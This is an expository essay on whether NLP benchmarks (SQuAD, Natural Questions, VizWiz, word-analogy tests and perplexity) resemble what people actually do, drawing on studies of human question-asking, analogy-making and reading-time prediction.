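Neither Natural Questions nor TyDi QA is a representative sample of what people ask. For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries of eight words or more with a Wikipedia page among the top results, and their filters dropped most questions beginning "how to". An ordinary question such as how to unblock a sink is therefore unlikely to be included. TyDi QA's writers were paid to ask about things that made them curious, and the guidelines discouraged them from asking for opinions. Lee and colleagues add that when annotators rely on a search engine to find the answers, the collection will favour whatever the search engine is good at finding. De Vries and colleagues rate Natural Questions as much more ecologically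 valid than SQuAD, though each user gets only a single question.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether training on SQuAD helps a model answer information-seeking questions. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on SQuAD and gave it TyDi QA's questions in a simplified form, with the right paragraph supplied. It scored an F1 of 73.4 in English, compared with 76.8 for the same model trained on TyDi QA and 84.2 for a person. They conclude that SQuAD's style of question has very limited value for training. That seems too strong for a difference of 3.4 points, although SQuAD had the advantage of far more English questions. The gap was much wider in the other languages, 56.4 against 79.0, but there the model trained on SQuAD also had to answer questions in languages that SQuAD does not contain.

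### Scores above the human baseline

According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, systems scored higher than people on both versions of SQuAD by 2019. But SQuAD's human baseline is modest. The workers who set it were advised to answer five questions every two minutes, and most mismatches between their answers were about where a phrase should begin or end.

For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people answer "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle" from the same page, and got 11 different correct answers. Fourteen people chose some version of "to the lungs", six chose something more anatomical, and five thought the page had no adequate short answer. On short answers, a single annotator scored only 57.5 F1 against the others. Combining the choices of 20 annotators into one prediction raised the score to 75.7. A system trained on thousands of annotations can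 likewise learn which answer annotators usually prefer, and so outscore any one of them without understanding the page any better.

The scores showing machines behind people on the Google collections date from 2020 or before, so they are no evidence that the models of 2026 fall short. In 2020 multilingual BERT scored 50.5 on TyDi QA's short answers, against 70.1 for a person, and the early systems for Natural Questions trailed people by even more. The comparison of search methods is less dated because it concerns which methods suit which kinds of question.

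### Blind people's questions and a robot to stump

VQA, a well-known collection of questions about photographs, shows especially clearly how questions depend on who asks them. It was partly inspired by the wish to help people with impaired sight, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who could see the photographs. De Vries and colleagues reproduce the instructions, which described a smart robot that understands images and told workers, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" Workers were to ask something that any human could easily answer from the picture but the robot probably could not.

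*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions that blind people had asked through a phone application. For several years, the application had let them photograph something, ask about it aloud and get an answer from a person. The most common question was "What is this?" Some questions were missing their first words because the recording started late, and some were chatty. One person asked whether the small bag or the tall one would be suitable for a gift, and said thank you. About a fifth of the questions required reading text, such as a label. The users could not check their pictures, so 28.63% of the 31,173 questions had no answer, often because the picture was blurred or did not show what the user was asking about.

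Three leading systems trained on a later version of VQA got only about 14% accuracy on these questions, where people got 75%. After further training on VizWiz, they reached about 47%. Roughly three quarters of the improvement came from questions with no answer, on which accuracy rose from about 7% to nearly 80%. So the systems mainly learned to say when a picture did not show what the person wanted to know, which they had little need to do on VQA. On the largest group, questions whose answer was neither a number nor yes or no, accuracy rose only from about 15% to 29%.

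The photographs differed as well as the questions, so the fall in accuracy is not all due to who asked. The published sample also doesn't fully represent what blind people ask, because Gurari and colleagues removed some 7,300 questions, mostly to protect privacy. These included questions with photographs of prescriptions, bank details or addressed letters, which are presumably among the things a blind person most needs read out.

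### Asking to learn and asking to test

Teachers and quizmasters ask questions whose answers they already know, and examinations and quizzes are real human activities. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, argue that research on question answering has two legitimate purposes, which people tend to confuse. They name one after Cranfield, where Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing a library. In this kind of research, the asker wants to learn something, and a good system satisfies its users. They name the other after Manchester, where Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence and where the television quiz *University Challenge* was made. In that kind, the asker knows the answer and wants to find out what the answerer can do.

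On this view, critics who object that SQuAD's question writers knew the answers have shown only that SQuAD is a kind of examination. A good examination can also have advantages over a sample of everyday questions. Quiz questions are designed to separate strong players from weak ones, and people accepted that IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the US quiz show *Jeopardy!* after 122 answers, whereas collections of users' questions need thousands of items, and even that may be too few. Everyday questions also reflect what people expect of the machine. Users of voice assistants learn to avoid complicated sentences and unusual names, so a test built from their requests would leave out much of what they would ask a better assistant.

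This is a good defence of questions written by people who know the answer, but a weak defence of SQuAD. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber think SQuAD fails by the standards of examinations too. People who write quiz questions take pride in them and try not to give the answer away, while SQuAD's workers wrote quickly with the paragraph's words fresh in their minds. Researchers later found shortcuts in the dataset, and others fooled SQuAD-trained systems by adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph. Success at one purpose also does not guarantee success at the other. Watson won its quiz and then struggled as a commercial product, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suspect this was partly because customers ask in order to learn.

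### Starting from what a reader needs to understand

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that designers of reading tests rarely decide what they should be testing. Designers choose questions because systems find them difficult, and when systems improve they look for more difficult ones. Dunietz and colleagues compare this to training as a sprinter by "glancing around the gym and adopting any exercises that look hard". They accept questions and answers as a format but object to letting difficulty decide the content. SQuAD's instructions did this by encouraging workers to ask hard questions without specifying what a reader of the paragraph should understand.

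Their alternative is to first write down what someone has to grasp from a certain kind of text, and then test all of it. In *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dunietz sets out a version for stories. It covers where everything is, when each event happens, how one event causes another, and why the characters act as they do. In an invented example, a boy hides his sister's letter in the stove and their father comes home cold. A worker writing SQuAD-style questions might well ask only what the boy hid, but a reader should also know where the letter is when the father strikes a match, what will happen to it, and why the boy suddenly shouts.

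By this standard, a reading test could be ecologically valid if it checked the understanding that ordinary reading requires, even if people rarely ask its questions. Hardly anyone reads a story asking where each object is at each moment, so questions about this would be at least as artificial as SQuAD's. They would still test something ordinary readers need, because a reader who loses track of the letter cannot follow the story. The approach depends on correctly listing what readers need to understand, however, and Dunietz and colleagues offer such a list only for short narratives. A lease would need a different list, because a tenant has little use for characters' motives and needs to know who must pay what, by when, and what happens if they don't.

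## Do people solve analogies the way word-analogy tests pose them?

People often use analogies in ordinary life. A teacher compares an atom to the solar system, and a mechanic who hears a rattle remembers another car that made the same noise. The problems in word-analogy tests are much narrower. The solver gets three words and has to supply a fourth. In the 2010s, one such test became a standard way to evaluate word vectors, the lists of numbers that many programs use to represent words, because simple arithmetic on the lists seemed to solve it.

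### The arithmetic

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple neural networks either to predict a word from the words around it or to predict the surrounding words from the word. The vectors come out of this training, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a program takes four steps:

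1. It computes a target, b − a + c, number by number.
2. It removes a, b and c from the possible answers.
3. It compares the target with the vector of every remaining word, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
4. It answers with the word that has the highest cosine.

The parallelogram model treats words as points and the relation between two words as the step from one to the other. If the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", the four words form a parallelogram, and a program that starts at "woman" and takes that step will arrive at "queen". The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this in 1973 as an account of how people solve analogies, and tested it with animal names.

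Real word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two per word. For "man is to king as woman is to what?", let "man" be (1, 1), "king" (1, 3) and "woman" (1.2, 1). The target is king − man + woman, or (1, 3) − (1, 1) + (1.2, 1) = (1.2, 3).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 3) | 0.998 |
| queen | (2, 3) | 0.979 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.919 |
| woman | (1.2, 1) | 0.880 |

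Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result that is still closest to "king", because the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar. The program answers "queen" only because it excludes "king", which was in the question.

The test has 19,544 items of 14 kinds. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into items. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 items like "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" Nine kinds are grammatical, such as plurals and past tenses. Of the other five, two cover capitals, and the rest cover cities and their states, currencies, and male and female terms such as "brother" and "sister". About 38% of the items are about which country or state a city belongs to, and fewer than 3% are of the famous male-and-female kind, according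 to the counts in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016).

The test accepts only an exact match, so a synonym counts as wrong. Mikolov and colleagues expected vectors with higher scores to be more useful in some applications, but the test gives no evidence of that. An analogy is also an odd way to ask for a fact, since anyone who wanted to know where Stockton is would ask which state it is in.

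### Allowing the question's own words as answers

Linzen checked how much the results with real vectors depend on the exclusion. The test's items keep related words together, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?", which gives the same target as before. When Linzen allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word to the target was the third word given ("king" in this example) in 93% of cases and the second ("woman") in another 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, made the same change with GloVe, another widely used set of vectors, and accuracy fell from 71.85% to 19.42%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy fell from 74% to 21% with vectors trained on Google News.

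A person who understood the task would not answer "king" either, as Linzen acknowledges, so excluding it is reasonable if the aim is only to get items right. But researchers had taken the scores as evidence that word vectors represent relations as consistent steps, and much of that apparent success comes from the exclusion. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the problem to the steps, which differ too much between word pairs for the arithmetic to work without the exclusion.

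Linzen also tested a program that ignored the first two words and answered with the nearest neighbour of the third. It got 70% of the plurals right, because words like "bananas" and "banana" are close together. Even moving in the opposite direction to the analogy gave the right plural 45% of the time. Overall, the nearest neighbour alone scored about 24%, compared with 60% for the full method, so using the first pair does improve accuracy a good deal.

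The usual score can still rank vectors wrongly, much as SQuAD did with search methods. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed in how many neighbouring words the training took into account. The set with the lowest score, 53%, gave the best evidence of consistent steps, because it beat the nearest-neighbour method by 42 points, compared with 36 and 33 for the other two.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested a more varied set of 98,000 items covering 40 relations and also found that accuracy fell as the words in an item got further apart. GloVe solved about 59% of the items on inflections, such as "student" and "students", but only about 8% of those on words formed with prefixes and suffixes, such as "govern" and "government".

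The steps varied even within a single relation. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten other pairs in which "re-" means "again". "Apply" and "reapply" led to the right answer, but "discover" and "rediscover" led to "marrying", and "acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée". An English speaker who noticed the prefix would answer "remarry" for all ten pairs.

Excluding the question's words also rules out some correct answers. Given "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the program cannot answer "white". The same problem affects the well-known claim that word vectors are biased because they complete "man is to doctor as woman is to..." with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues point out that the standard program could not have answered "doctor". When they asked the question with "he" and "she", they got "nurse" with the exclusion and "doctor" without it. But a program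 without the exclusion usually repeats one of the question's words, so "doctor" isn't evidence of fairness either. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

### How people judge the same relations

In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) gave people several hundred analogies to complete, covering many relations, including part and whole, cause and effect, and worker and tool. About 30 people answered each item. On average, about half of them gave the most common answer, and on one item the most common answer came from 6%. Rogers and colleagues illustrate why people might differ with "Trout is to river as lion is to what?", which could reasonably be answered "den", "savanna" or even "zoo". A test that accepts one word per item would mark many sensible answers wrong, although items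 on capitals and plurals leave less room for disagreement.

Peterson and colleagues compared how well two rules predicted what people wrote: the parallelogram rule, and a simpler one that ignored the first pair and ranked words by their nearness to the third word. Where the two differed, the simpler rule ranked people's answers higher 57% of the time with GloVe and 54% of the time with the vectors of Mikolov and colleagues. The parallelogram rule did about as well as the simpler rule on the most common answers but worse on the rest. Nearness to the third word, which inflates the scores of word vectors, therefore also helps to predict people's answers, perhaps because rushed or confused people write down a word related to the last one they read.

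To reduce this influence, Peterson and colleagues asked other people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in one pair of words was to the relation in another. The parallelogram predicted these ratings well for pairs like "farmer" and "tractor". When it compared only the directions of the steps, as is usual with word vectors, it failed for synonyms and opposites. They also tested two properties that any measure of distance between fixed points must have:

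- *Symmetry.* The distance between two steps is the same in either order. For 75 of 500 randomly chosen comparisons, however, reversing the order changed the average rating significantly, where chance alone would produce about 25. "Angry : smile" followed by "exhausted : run" averaged 4.76, presumably because an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted one doesn't want to run. In the reverse order, "exhausted : run" comes first and suggests that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger, and the average was 2.36.
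- *The triangle inequality.* If one step is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be far apart. People see that a nurse is to a patient as a mother is to a baby, and that a mother is to a baby as a frog is to a tadpole. They do not accept that a nurse is to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Nine of twelve such sets of three pairs clearly broke the rule.

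*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), an earlier report of this work, reports average ratings of about 5.4 out of 7 for the acceptable comparisons in these sets and about 3.0 for the unacceptable ones. The researchers picked these sets expecting them to break the rule, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are. The randomly chosen comparisons are a better guide. Among them, order mattered in roughly a tenth of cases beyond what chance would produce.

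The explanation in both experiments is that two words can be related in several ways, and people pick the relation that fits the other pair. For example, a mother cares for her baby and is also its parent. If each word has a single fixed vector, there is only one difference between the vectors for "mother" and "baby", so the vectors cannot represent this choice. Peterson and colleagues leave open the possibility that vectors that change with context would do better.

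Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suggest that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if it does not describe how people produce one. They had people rate completions by humans and by language models. Where a model's completions fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, raters also tended to prefer them, but they showed no such preference where the model's completions were closer to the third word. The link between fit and rating is weak, with a correlation of 0.16 that rose only to 0.24 after the researchers adjusted the vectors to fit parallelograms better.

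### Analogies in examinations and at work

Peterson and colleagues write that word vectors offer a chance to test the parallelogram theory in "ecologically valid contexts". The phrase fits the materials, since the vectors come from ordinary text and cover nearly the whole vocabulary. But the task still uses four-term analogies, which they associate mainly with teaching and standardised tests.

People meet such items in exams. The SAT included them until 2005, and the Miller Analogies Test, which US graduate schools used for admissions, consisted entirely of them. Both tests were multiple-choice. Rogers and colleagues note that without options to choose from, students would give a range of answers that were wrong to varying degrees. Critics of the SAT items complained that they were ambiguous, rewarded guessing and resembled puzzles.

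An admissions test does not have to resemble university work if its scores predict how well applicants will do there. The prediction relies on abilities that tend to be correlated in people, who often gain both a large vocabulary and practice in reasoning from years of reading. These abilities may not be correlated in a machine, so making a similar prediction from GPT-3's better-than-average score on SAT analogies would require separate evidence.

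Outside examinations, people usually have to think of the comparison themselves. Psychologists have found it hard to get people to do this in the laboratory. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also harm the healthy tissue around it. The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but most readers did not think of using the story until the experimenters suggested it.

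The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, however, sat in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that the scientists used analogies readily. When an experiment gave an odd result, someone would recall a similar experiment, or a related organism in which the same thing had happened. Most comparisons were with closely related work in biology, and the scientists used more distant ones mainly to explain an idea.

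The two kinds of study differ in more than setting, so this contrast does not show that people reason well at work and badly in laboratories. The biologists were experts and could draw on anything they knew, while Gick and Holyoak's readers had to retrieve one particular story that had little in common with the problem on the surface. An experimenter also knows when a reader has missed the analogy, but an observer at a meeting can count only the analogies people make, not the useful ones they miss.

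Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar later asked ordinary people to invent their own analogies for a political problem, Canada's budget deficit. Many produced analogies that shared the problem's structure but came from quite different subjects. This task was also artificial, but people could choose the comparison, and they did much better than the earlier experiments would suggest. Those experiments tested whether people would find the experimenter's analogy, which made people look worse at analogy than they are.

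Word-analogy items leave out the step that Gick and Holyoak's readers found hard. The solver already knows that there is an analogy and which pair to compare with, and has only to identify the relation and complete the second pair. The items also do not test whether someone can judge how far to trust a comparison, as scientists must. Rogers and colleagues give the example that Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Someone might infer from this that Mars could support life, but the resemblance does not guarantee it.

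### The dispute over language models

Language models do not need the vector rule, because they can answer an analogy as they answer any other question. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3, without solved examples, matched or exceeded average human accuracy on several kinds of problem, including four-term word analogies, number patterns modelled on a well-known intelligence test, and letter strings. A simple letter-string item is "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" The last letter moves on by one, so the answer is i j k m.

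*Response* (2023) argued that the methods were insufficient to establish a general ability, since a model trained on a large part of the internet may have learned the usual forms of such puzzles. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested for this kind of learning by changing the familiar details of tasks but keeping the reasoning the same, for example by moving arithmetic from base 10 to base 9. A general procedure should still work after such a change. On most tasks, GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance under the new conditions, but worse than under the usual ones.

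Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell applied this idea to letter strings by shuffling the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins d, a, t, k, r, m, and d a t k becomes d a t r, then a t k r should become a t k m. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but solvers can no longer rely on the order they memorised. People's accuracy stayed high on the altered items, while the GPT models' accuracy fell.

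Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered items also require keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and that models of the time were bad at counting. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it solved them about as well as people did. In their view, the model could already identify the relation but couldn't do the counting.

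In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests and found that the GPT models also lost accuracy when the blank in a number pattern was in an unusual place, while people coped well. On analogies between short stories, the order of the two answer choices affected the models but not people. Difficulty with counting is a good explanation for the results with shuffled alphabets, but it doesn't explain the effect of answer order.

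The dispute is about construct validity, that is, whether a correct answer comes from identifying the relation or from something else. The critics tested this with shuffled alphabets, which made the items even less like ordinary language. More natural items would have been less useful here because the models' training data would have been more likely to contain similar ones.

These experiments tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. More recent results on word analogies favour the models. Liu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, the items that Peterson and colleagues had given to people. Raters scored the completions from five of the six models higher on average than people's, though by less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave 6.38 to "shock", which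 models offered, and 5.62 to "chaos", the best human answer.

Most of the models' advantage came from people's less common answers, which were often weak. The models gave their most frequent answer 85% of the time, compared with 64% for people, partly because the researchers' settings for the open models excluded improbable words. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse. The study also used only items in the familiar format, so it doesn't establish whether current models could handle altered ones.

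The ratings are also an imperfect standard. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", raters preferred "author" to "subject", because people readily think of a person writing a diary. But a diary is also about a person, and on that reading "subject" is just as good.

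## Do people predict the next word, and what does it mean to beat them at it?

Of the four tests, next-word prediction looks the least like ordinary life, since people don't normally stop after each word to guess the next. But they do finish each other's sentences, and many psychologists think that readers and listeners constantly anticipate what is coming without noticing it. How closely the test resembles something people do therefore depends on whether "prediction" means deliberate guessing or this unnoticed anticipation. The claim that language models predict better than people is ambiguous in the same way.

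### How surprisal and perplexity work

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The mean is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. A model that divided its probability equally among four words each time, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which change the surprisals but not the perplexity. They call the average surprisal the model's *loss* or *log-perplexity*.

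Perplexity depends on how a model divides up the text. The three words above have a total surprisal of 6 bits. If another model reads them as six tokens, or pieces of words, with the same total surprisal, its mean is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the text equally well. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size, so scores from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

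### Shannon's game and the cloze test

In 1951 Claude Shannon used a guessing game to estimate how much information English text contains. A player guessed a passage one character at a time, including spaces, and kept guessing each character until they got it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. In one passage of 102 characters, the player guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

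Shannon then imagined that the player had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the passage from the list of numbers alone, since a 3 for a character would mean that the twin's third guess was right. The list therefore contains all the information in the passage, but it can be written much more briefly because it consists mostly of ones. Shannon estimated from such lists that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous hundred. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the figure would be about 4.75.

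He used the players' guesses to measure the language rather than their skill. The game worked because fluent speakers know a lot about which letters and words tend to follow which, even if they never play guessing games.

Two years later Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test, in which readers restore words deleted from a passage. Taylor used it to measure how readable a text was. Language teachers still set similar exercises, so people do fill in missing words, though mainly in classrooms. Psychologists often use a version in which people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. They estimate how predictable a word is from the share of people who give it.

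Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), explain why asking people to write the next word works badly for unlikely words. After "I purchased a", few people would write "banana" and almost nobody would write "cassowary". Researchers might need millions of participants to measure how much likelier one is than the other. A language model gives a probability for both at once.

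### People against language models

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Lawrence Chan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, directly compared people with language models on text from web pages. In one game, the player saw the beginning of a text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer, then moved on to the next. About 60 people played, and they were right roughly three times in ten, less often than even fairly small language models.

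Measuring people's perplexity was harder, because nobody can give a probability to each of some 50,000 tokens. In the other game, players therefore saw two tokens, the actual next token and an alternative proposed by a language model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability a player would have given the right token.

If only three words were possible, and a player thought "tea" twice as likely as "coffee" and four times as likely as "soup", the three probabilities would be in the ratio 1 : ½ : ¼. They must add up to 1, so the probability of "tea" would be 1 / 1.75, or about 0.57. With 50,000 tokens, the researchers could ask about only a small sample of the alternatives. They weighted each answer to allow for how often the model would have proposed that alternative.

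In this game too, people did worse than small models, including Ada, a small version of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues cautioned that the players had little practice, and thought a few more hours might let people beat some older models, though not modern ones. The perplexity estimate also depends on people giving sensible odds for very unlikely tokens, which few have experience doing.

The small models in this comparison could barely write a coherent page. A system can therefore beat people at guessing tokens and still be much worse than them at most of what they do with language.

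### Were they doing the same task?

In a comment on the experiment, Jacob Cannell argued that the people and the models had not done the same task. A model receives the text directly and is trained only to predict text, while a person has to read a screen, learn an unfamiliar game and use a mouse, with almost no practice. Cannell argued that a fair contest would require connecting the model to a robot that viewed the same screen and moved the same mouse, and that an ordinary language model could not play at all under those conditions.

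Cannell thought that the brain probably learns language through something like next-word prediction, but that the prediction game does not measure this ability. Measuring it directly would require a sophisticated neural interface. A person who had never played the game would score terribly but might be an excellent proofreader. Since nobody wants token predictions for their own sake, Cannell would compare people and models on tasks that depend on prediction, such as reading, writing and mathematics. People were well ahead on these tasks at the time.

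Jay Bailey replied that people rely on a calculator's answers even though it does not see the sum on paper or use neurons to solve it. Bailey would say a machine outperforms people if it scores higher through whatever interface suits it, provided that it also works reliably on the range of material people need. A model that had only memorised a small collection of texts would not meet this condition. Bailey agreed that next-token prediction, unlike proofreading, has no commercial value of its own.

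Bailey and Cannell are answering different questions. Bailey asks whether a machine could take over a task, and for that question the machine's advantages are no more unfair than a calculator's. But Bailey also says nobody needs this task done, so the result matters only if we can learn something from it about other tasks. Cannell asks how well people predict language, and is right that a game played with a mouse may underestimate them. Cannell's proposed alternative is less convincing than it was, because people no longer have such a clear advantage at the other tasks. OpenAI's models, for example, now solve open problems in mathematics.

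### Prediction during reading

Psychologists can study people's unnoticed predictions by timing how they read. If people anticipate upcoming words, they should read predictable ones faster. Oh and Linzen describe two ways to measure reading time. In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a device records how long the reader's eyes rest on each word.

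Both methods show that people read predictable words faster. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that reading time increases roughly linearly with surprisal over a very wide range of probabilities. A drop in a word's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 slows a reader about as much as a drop from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, because each halving adds one bit of surprisal. Surprisal, which the benchmark is based on, is therefore related to ordinary reading, even though the benchmark's task looks nothing like it.

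To test how closely a language model's predictions match readers' expectations, researchers first predict reading times from simpler properties, such as word length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisals and measure how much the fit improves. In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. From about 2022, researchers using more powerful models found the opposite. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models within several model families predicted text better but reading times worse. They traced much of the misfit to names, which slow readers down more than the larger models' surprisals predict.

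Oh and Linzen reproduced the whole pattern, in which the fit to human reading first improves and then worsens as models get better at prediction. They used many models and two sets of data, one from self-paced reading of articles and stories and the other from eye tracking of newspaper editorials. Their explanation is that current models predict words that ordinary readers could not.

One explanation is that the models remember far more of their training text than people remember of what they read. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model will give "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers have never learned the name or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child encounters at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models trained on less text fit reading times better, which supports this explanation, though Oh and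 Linzen call some of the evidence preliminary and correlational.

The models also have a nearly perfect memory for the text in front of them. When a passage occurs twice, they predict the repeat almost word for word. People don't predict it that closely, and they speed up less on the repeat than they would if they remembered the exact words. People also often have serious trouble reading "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb, but the models' surprisals predict only slight difficulty.

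These results count against Cannell's suggestion that people may, without noticing, predict as well as models or better. At least for names and repeated passages, people's unnoticed predictions also seem less accurate than models'. But reading times do not give a perplexity score for people, because they show which words slow readers down, not the probability a reader gave each word.

They also complicate the use of perplexity as a measure of human-like understanding. Up to a point, a model with lower perplexity is a better model of a reader. Past that point, perplexity falls partly because the model retains information that readers forget, which makes it less like them. This is a problem for psychologists who want to explain reading, but not for people who want to look up facts such as Elvis's birthplace.

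### Do people need to predict in order to understand?

People read predictable words faster, but this does not prove that they predicted them. In "She spread the warm bread with butter", a reader may read "butter" quickly because it fits well with the words before it, even if they had not thought of it beforehand.

In *Is prediction necessary to understand language? Probably not*, Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani (2016) accept that people sometimes predict and that it helps them, but deny that understanding depends on it. They point out that not everyone appears to predict. In a study in India, highly literate listeners looked at a picture of the right object before they heard its name, whereas listeners with little schooling looked only once they heard it. Those listeners could still follow a conversation without predicting. Everyday speech is also often fast, noisy and careless, which makes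 it hard to predict.

Huettig and Mani also object to how psychologists collect the evidence. Many experiments use slow, clear speech, sentences with an obvious ending and a screen showing only a few objects, which makes prediction unusually easy and useful. This is Brunswik's complaint about unrepresentative situations. Studies of people reading newspaper editorials are less open to this objection, but they don't solve the "butter" problem.

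If Huettig and Mani are right, even the predictions people make without noticing are only an aid to understanding, and a test of prediction measures only one of several such aids. Perplexity could still be a good test of a machine, even if people never predicted anything, provided that a machine cannot predict well without understanding.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended this view with the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To give that name a high probability, a reader or a model has to have followed the plot and weighed the clues. More generally, the words of a text depend on grammar, facts, motives and arguments, so a system that predicts all kinds of text well must have learned a good deal about all of these. The blogger nostalgebraist also stresses that prediction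 is what a language model is trained to do.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) connects perplexity to a more natural-sounding test, in which an ideal judge reads a text by a person and tries to establish that the model did not write it. The judge knows exactly how probable each word is in human writing and in the model's. The average evidence per word is the model's average surprisal minus the lowest average that any predictor could achieve. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require about 10 bits of evidence, so the judge needs about 100 words if this excess is 0.1 bits, and about 200 if better training halves it. Lower perplexity therefore means that the model can pass for a person over a longer stretch of text.

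The ideal judge is unlike any human judge, and it can identify a text as machine-written from details that have little to do with the text's quality. Liu estimated that scaling up a GPT model until it produced human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were contributing to mathematical research for far less. Evidently a machine can do useful science long before an ideal judge would mistake its writing for a human's.

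Another objection is that an average hides which words matter. Suppose a lease of 5,000 words contains "not" in ten crucial places, and a model gives the word a probability of 0.1 each time, where a better model gives it 0.9. The first model's loss is about 3.2 bits higher at each place, or 32 bits in all. That averages 0.006 bits per word over the whole lease, which raises a perplexity of 10 to only about 10.04, even though a tenant who misread those ten words would be in serious trouble.

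A defender of perplexity can plausibly reply that models learn common words and phrases early in training, so a strong model can reduce its perplexity further only by improving on the hard words. But some hard words require memory and others require inference. Remembering "Tupelo" and working out the name of the murderer both reduce perplexity, and the score doesn't show which of them a model has done. This is a problem of construct validity, regardless of how natural the task is.

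A model can also have a better (lower) perplexity than another while being wrong more often. Suppose one model gives each correct word a probability of 0.45 but gives 0.55 to some wrong word. Its top choice is never right, and its perplexity is about 2.2. Another model gives nine correct words out of ten a probability of 0.9, and the tenth a probability of 0.0001. Its top choice is right nine times in ten, but the one confident error raises its perplexity to about 2.8. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, analyses this trade-off mathematically. A more confident model will have a lower perplexity only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher.

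GPT-3 gives some support to both sides. It predicted the next word much better than earlier models did, and it could also learn new tasks from a few examples, which *scaling hypothesis* describes as a surprising benefit of its size. But its prediction score gave little idea of what it could do. In the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant insists that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, the score that Brown and colleagues reported.

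### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to decide how far AI companies should let their models advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, observes that he did not say where the first limit should be. A week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than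 people AI can get*.

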